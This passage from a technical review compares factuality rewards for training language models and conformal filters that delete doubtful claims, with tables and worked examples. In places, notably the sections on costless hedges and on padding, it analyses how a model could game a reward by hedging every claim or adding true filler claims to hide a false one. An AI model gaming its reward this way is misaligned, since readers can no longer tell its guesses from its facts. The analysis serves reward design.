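| Training | Precision | Recall | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2 | 79.4 | 65.6 |
| Reliability labels and rewritten answers | 70.8 | 73.1 | 69.1 |
| The same, then guidance from a larger model | 69.7 | 76.8 | 70.6 |

The model's answers became about 63% shorter, a much bigger change than the fall in recall suggests. Recall is capped once an answer has $K$ supported claims, so an answer can lose facts beyond that number without lowering its recall.

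The labels influence the answer. When Luo and colleagues changed labels from unreliable to reliable, answers got longer, and they got shorter with the opposite change. Qwen3-14B's F1@K on biographies rose from 43.5 to 54.7 with the full method, but only to 48.1 when it trained on the rewritten answers without labels.

The two methods would treat the birth date differently. Luo and colleagues found that a cutoff of 40% to 50% worked best. A reasoning step with 60% of its claims supported therefore counts as reliable, and GPT-5 is instructed to state reliable content without hedging. They chose the cutoff by F1@K, which favours any claim whose probability of being supported is above half the score. Scores in that experiment ranged from about 55 to 81, so this rule gives cutoffs of 27% to 40%. A developer who wants fewer false claims would need a higher cutoff.

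Evidence from short questions also favours separating the two decisions. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a separately trained selector that chose which answers to show reduced the error rate and let more answers through, while reinforcement learning gave inconclusive results. But on one test, the selector did more harm than good when it was calibrated on a different dataset. This suggests that confidence learned on one kind of question may be misleading on another.

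### When a hedge costs nothing

If a scorer never penalises hedged claims, a model can avoid penalties by putting "possibly" in front of everything. With the scorer in the fourth row of the first table, a biography of ten hedged claims would keep the all-or-nothing reward even if all ten were false. The reader would see "possibly" before both guesses and facts the model is sure of, so the word wouldn't help tell them apart. This is a strong objection to exempting hedges, and it applies equally to exempting refusals and disclaimers.

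One option is to score the model's stated confidence. If a model gives a claim confidence $q$, and $z$ is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, the Brier score gives a penalty of $(z-q)^2$. A model that is 60% sure of a birth date has an expected penalty of 0.24 if it states 60% and 0.40 if it states 100%. A model that hedges every claim also has a larger expected penalty than one that states its actual confidence. For a claim that is 95% likely to be true, the expected penalty is 0.17 at a stated confidence of 60% and 0.05 at 95%.

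A model that states its confidence honestly must still decide which claims to include. The joint reward that Liu and Wang tried gives each claim $z+1-(z-q)^2-0.6$. If the model states its true confidence $p$, the expected reward is $0.4+p^2$. This is positive even when $p=0$, so the model could gain by listing claims it is certain are false and giving them zero confidence. Removing the constant 1 and replacing the 0.6 with a penalty of $\varepsilon$ per claim makes the expected reward $p^2-\varepsilon$. A penalty of 0.6 would then exclude any claim below 77% confidence, while a penalty of 0.3 would admit the birth date, labelled as 60% likely.

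The other response is to penalize missing content, since the strict reward otherwise has no penalty for omission. With the checklist reward that Wang and colleagues tested in 2026, omitting a birth date that is one of ten required points lowers the reward by at least 0.04. The loss can reach 0.14 if every other required point is covered, because optional points earn credit only when no required point is missing. The checklist can also discourage vagueness, since "in the 1870s" wouldn't earn credit if the checklist asked for the exact date. But it doesn't necessarily push the model to guess. If the model is 60% confident of the date and the rest of the biography has a 63% chance of being fully grounded, stating the date would on average gain between 0.024 and 0.084 through coverage and lose 0.126 through the all-grounded term.

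A checklist works less well against hedges. If the judge accepts "possibly on 12 March 1874" as covering the birth date and doesn't treat it as an unsupported claim, the model gets the credit without risking a penalty. To prevent this, the judge would have to give a hedged point less credit than a plain one, or score the confidence the model expresses.

Cruder penalties for missing content have had mixed results. Wang, Yang and colleagues rewarded a model for making as many claims as it did before training. It made more claims, but it was less accurate than with their other penalties on all three sets of long questions. They also rewarded answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's, but this hardly increased the number of claims, perhaps because the judge disliked the false claims in the original model's longer answers.

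A developer can also penalize hedges directly, as *ClaimDiff-RL* does for image captions. But the number of hedges it allows without penalty depends on length, not on how likely the model is to be wrong. For biographies of equal length, it would allow as many hedges about a famous person as about an obscure one, even though the model is far more likely to make mistakes about the obscure person.

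## What each error rate costs in lost claims when answers are filtered

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and delete doubtful claims from the finished answer, which researchers call conformal filtering. Because the draft is fixed, anyone with labelled claims can count how many true ones the filter deletes. Losses vary widely even at the same error target. On one set of medical answers, three filters with a 10% familywise target kept 2%, 31% and 50% of the claims.

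### A cutoff learned from labelled answers

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduces the filtering method. GPT-4 answers a question and splits its answer into claims, and each claim gets a confidence score. One of the paper's two practical scores counts how many of five more sampled answers to the same question support the claim. The filter deletes every claim that scores below a cutoff.

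Labelled answers determine the cutoff. For each one, the developer finds the lowest cutoff that would leave only true claims, which lies just above the score of the most confident false claim. With $n$ labelled answers and a target error rate $\alpha$, the filter uses the $k$-th smallest of these safe cutoffs, where

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

Suppose nine labelled answers have safe cutoffs of 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.95. For a target error rate of 20%, $k$ is 8, so the filter uses the eighth-smallest cutoff and deletes every claim that scores below 0.8. For 10%, $k$ is 9 and the cutoff rises to 0.95. For 5%, $k$ is 10, which is more than the number of labelled answers, so the filter must delete every claim.

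If a new answer comes from the same source as the nine labelled ones, its own safe cutoff is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is no higher than the eighth smallest of the nine is therefore 8/10. In general,

$$\Pr(\text{every remaining claim is true})\ge 1-\alpha$$

The guarantee holds even if claims depend on each other or the scores are poor. Poor scores raise the cutoff, so the filter removes more true claims.

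Mohri and Hashimoto labelled 50 answers by hand for each of three tasks. Only about a quarter of GPT-4's biographies were error-free before filtering. With a target error rate of 20%, about 80% were error-free, but the filter removed around half of the claims. It reduced a biography of the Romanian activist Zamfir Ralli-Arbore to two sentences giving the years of birth and death, nationality, region and occupation. The filter removed fewer claims on tasks where GPT-4 made fewer errors. On questions from Google searches, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share of error-free answers by about 15 points, and on mathematics problems, removing a tenth raised it by a similar amount.

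### Better scores keep more claims

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, applied a version of the filter to GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions. They combined four confidence scores and chose the weights that kept the most claims. At a 10% target, this raised the share of claims kept from 24% to 39%.

Cherian and colleagues also tried fixing the share of claims to keep and letting the error rate vary. Aiming to keep at least 70% of each answer, they reported the probability that the filtered answer was free of errors, which ranged from 50% to 85%. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee required deleting almost the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee left it nearly intact. In biographies, the scores were less reliable indicators of whether claims were true, so they allowed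 up to three false claims per answer.

A varying error rate is informative for a reader but does not keep errors rare. Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, consider it unsuitable for medicine and law, and keep the rate fixed. Three language models estimate the probability that each claim is true, and the method takes a weighted average. It then ranks the claims from surest to least sure and keeps the longest list for which

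$$\hat p_1\hat p_2\cdots\hat p_k\ge\tau$$

The product estimates the probability that every claim in the list is true, which is also the expected all-or-nothing reward. Because the estimates are imperfect, labelled answers determine $\tau$ separately for each group of questions.

Noh and colleagues compared three filters on the medical questions and on biographies. The table shows the share of all claims each filter kept. Every filter came within about two percentage points of its target.

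| Answers | Target familywise rate | One cutoff for all answers | Cutoff varies by question | Product of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 20% | 6% | 56% | 71% |
| Medical | 10% | 2% | 31% | 50% |
| Medical | 5% | 1% | 18% | 30% |
| Biographies | 20% | 2% | 19% | 43% |
| Biographies | 10% | 1% | 11% | 25% |
| Biographies | 5% | 1% | 6% | 13% |

The first filter is Mohri and Hashimoto's. At a 20% target, it kept only 2% of the biography claims in the table, but about half in their own experiment. Their biographies came from GPT-4, and they checked the claims by hand with Google. The biographies in the table came from the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, and an automatic check against Wikipedia labeled their claims. The target alone is therefore a poor guide to how many claims a filter will delete.

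A single cutoff is fragile because it depends on the most confident false claim in each answer. In the example with nine answers, one confident error raised the cutoff from 0.8 to 0.95 when the target fell to 10%. Mislabeling a high-scoring true claim as false has the same effect.

### The same filter with a limit on the false share

Most of these filters use the familywise criterion. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026), for example, still defines a safe cutoff as one that leaves only correct claims. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster and colleagues limit the false discovery rate instead, again on the medical questions. If a cutoff of $\tau$ leaves $S_i(\tau)$ true and $V_i(\tau)$ false claims in answer $i$, the two losses are

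$$L_i^{\text{any}}(\tau)=\mathbf 1[V_i(\tau)\ge1],\qquad L_i^{\text{share}}(\tau)=\frac{V_i(\tau)}{\max(S_i(\tau)+V_i(\tau),\,1)}$$

Suppose a draft has five claims. Three are true, with scores of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, and two are false, with scores of 0.90 and 0.40.

| Cutoff | Claims kept | Loss for any false claim | False share | True claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 5 | 1 | 40% | 3 |
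| 0.50 | 4 | 1 | 25% | 3 |
| 0.70 | 3 | 1 | 33% | 2 |
| 0.85 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 0.92 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 1 |

Raising the cutoff cannot increase the first loss. But raising it from 0.50 to 0.85 doubles the share of remaining claims that are false, because the filter deletes two true claims and keeps the high-confidence false one.

This causes trouble for the standard method, which starts with a lenient cutoff and stops at the first one that meets the target. If the average false share can go up again, that cutoff may have met the target by luck. Prinster and colleagues search in the other direction. They start with the strictest cutoff and lower it for as long as

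$$\frac{1+\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i^{\text{share}}(\tau)}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

The 1 in the numerator stands for the new answer and assumes the worst, that all its claims are false.

The theorem limits the expected share of false claims to the target $\alpha$ plus an extra term. That term is small if the loss changes smoothly with the cutoff and no single labelled answer has much influence on the chosen cutoff. The share of false claims in an answer jumps whenever a claim is removed, so it doesn't strictly meet the smoothness condition. The experiment is therefore the main evidence that the method works for filtering claims. For targets from 0.5% to 10%, the average share of false claims over 25 random splits of the data stayed at or below the target.

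The filter also kept at least as many true claims as two alternatives, and often many more. Prinster and colleagues plot this comparison without giving exact figures. One alternative replaces each answer's false share with the highest value it reaches at any stricter cutoff. In the five-claim draft, at a cutoff of 0.50, it would use 50% instead of the real share of 25%. The other, Learn Then Test, must ensure a high probability that the average false share is within the limit, which requires a safety margin.

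*IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) uses a form of Learn Then Test to filter image descriptions. It chooses among up to 20,000 cutoffs using 400 labelled examples, and applies a Bonferroni correction because it tests so many. The correction turns a nominal limit of 10% into a guaranteed limit of 17%. A filter that limits the share of false claims can thus include a familywise correction, applied across cutoffs rather than claims.

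### Why 10% means two different things

The published medical results don't allow an exact comparison of the two criteria at the same target, because Noh and colleagues report the share of all claims kept, while Prinster and colleagues report the share of true claims kept. If 80% of a draft's claims were true, keeping 50% of all claims would mean keeping at most 62.5% of the true ones.

With the same scores, the same labels and one cutoff for all answers, the FDR filter never deletes more claims than the familywise filter. The FDR never exceeds the FWER, so every cutoff that meets the familywise target also meets the FDR target.

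The earlier biography has 40 candidate claims, ten each with probabilities of 0.99, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 of being true. The table shows how many an ideal filter would keep for each error rate if errors were independent and the filter had each claim's true probability.

| Target | Claims kept, familywise | True claims kept, familywise | Claims kept, FDR | True claims kept, FDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 17% | 18 | 57% |
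| 10% | 10 | 33% | 24 | 73% |
| 20% | 11 | 36% | 34 | 92% |

At a 10% target, the FDR filter keeps more than twice as many true claims as the familywise filter, but its answer has a 92% chance of containing at least one false claim. The expected share of false claims in the familywise filter's answer is 1%. An FDR limit of 1% would keep the same ten claims as a familywise limit of 10%, so a developer who changes the criterion should also reconsider the target.

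Mohri and Hashimoto found a smaller benefit when they relaxed their criterion to require that at least 70% of the claims in each biography be true, instead of all of them, with the same probability of $1-\alpha$. The filter deleted fewer claims, but they describe the gains as small. Clustered errors could explain this. If most claims about an obscure person are false, a filter needs a high cutoff for that biography to meet either criterion. Also, 50 biographies are too few to measure the difference precisely.

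Mistakes in the labels cause the familywise criterion to remove even more claims. In the medical data, GPT-3.5-Turbo labelled each claim by checking it against a reference answer, so a true claim that the reference leaves out can count as false. Such mistakes barely change the average false share, but they add up over a long answer, as a verifier's do under the all-or-nothing reward, so the familywise filter would need a much higher cutoff.

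### Empty answers and unfamiliar questions

Because an empty answer counts as error-free, a filter that empties 90% of answers meets a 10% familywise target even if every remaining answer contains an error. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested filters on models given a reference text. When the target share of error-free answers was high, the filters kept few true claims and emptied many answers. They recommend also reporting the share of answers that still contain a claim and the share of those that are error-free. For example, if a filter empties half the answers and 80% of the rest are error-free, the usual measure gives 90%.

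The guarantee also holds only on average over questions. In the biographies that Noh and colleagues tested, filtering with a single cutoff and a 20% familywise target left no false claims in 74% of answers about people with little-viewed Wikipedia pages, compared with 85% for people with the most-viewed pages. Calibrating each group separately reduces such differences but requires enough labelled answers for every group.

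Neither version protects against a change in the questions. Noh and colleagues calibrated their filter on easier medical questions and tested it on harder ones. The target was 80% clean answers, but the filter achieved 65% to 77%, depending on the group. Giving more weight to the labelled answers that most resembled the test questions raised this to 75% to 84%.

Changing the model can cause a similar problem. Chen, Chen and colleagues calibrated filters on claims written by GPT-4 and applied them to answers from smaller models. The share of clean answers could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics, and it dropped sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding such false claims to the calibration data restored the guarantee, but the filter then removed every claim from many more answers.

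### What this means for choosing a reward

Training changes a model's answers, so a developer who wants both a factuality reward and a guarantee should calibrate the filter after training ends, on new labelled answers from the trained model. The filter then limits the error rate on similar questions. A reward doesn't guarantee such a limit, but it can change what the model writes before filtering.

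A filter only deletes claims, so it can't supply a missing fact. In practice, it also doesn't replace a doubtful birth date with just the decade. Mohri and Hashimoto's theory allows falling back on a vaguer statement, but their implementation only removes claims. A reward can teach a model to supply missing facts or make doubtful ones vaguer. It can also teach padding and refusal, which a filter can't add to a draft.

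The losses under filtering don't predict the losses under training. Qwen3-8B lost almost no true claims per biography when trained with binary RAR, whereas Mohri and Hashimoto's filter deleted about half of the claims in GPT-4's biographies. But the trained model still made about five false claims per biography, so its error rate was far above those the filters guarantee. Its small loss of true claims doesn't show that a model can reach a low familywise error rate without losing many more.

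Filtering also shows how many true claims are lost because of poor confidence estimates. If every true claim scored above every false one, a suitable cutoff for each answer would keep all the true claims under either criterion. Improving the scores doesn't necessarily take a large model. When a reference text was available, a small model trained to judge whether one text supports another did as well as language models that needed over 100 times as much computation. To avoid losing true claims, a reward designer likewise has reason to improve a model's confidence estimates before making the reward stricter.

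Developers can also use labelled drafts to compare rewards before training, which takes little compute. They can apply each cutoff to a draft and calculate the reward for the claims that remain. In the five-claim draft, the all-or-nothing reward and precision are both highest when only the claim with the highest confidence remains. F1@5 is highest when four claims remain, one of them false, and so is a reward that adds 1 for each true claim and subtracts 1 for each false one. Averaging these results over many drafts shows how strongly each reward favours deletion, but not whether the model would find another way to raise the reward.

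Padding is one such way, and it can weaken an FDR filter added after training. Suppose a model trained with a fractional reward has learned to add ten filler claims, all true and certain, to the five-claim draft. At a cutoff of 0.85, the false share falls from 50% to 8%, so the answer meets a 10% limit even though it still contains the false claim. The single-cutoff familywise filter would still need a cutoff above 0.90 to remove that claim, because filler doesn't change its score.
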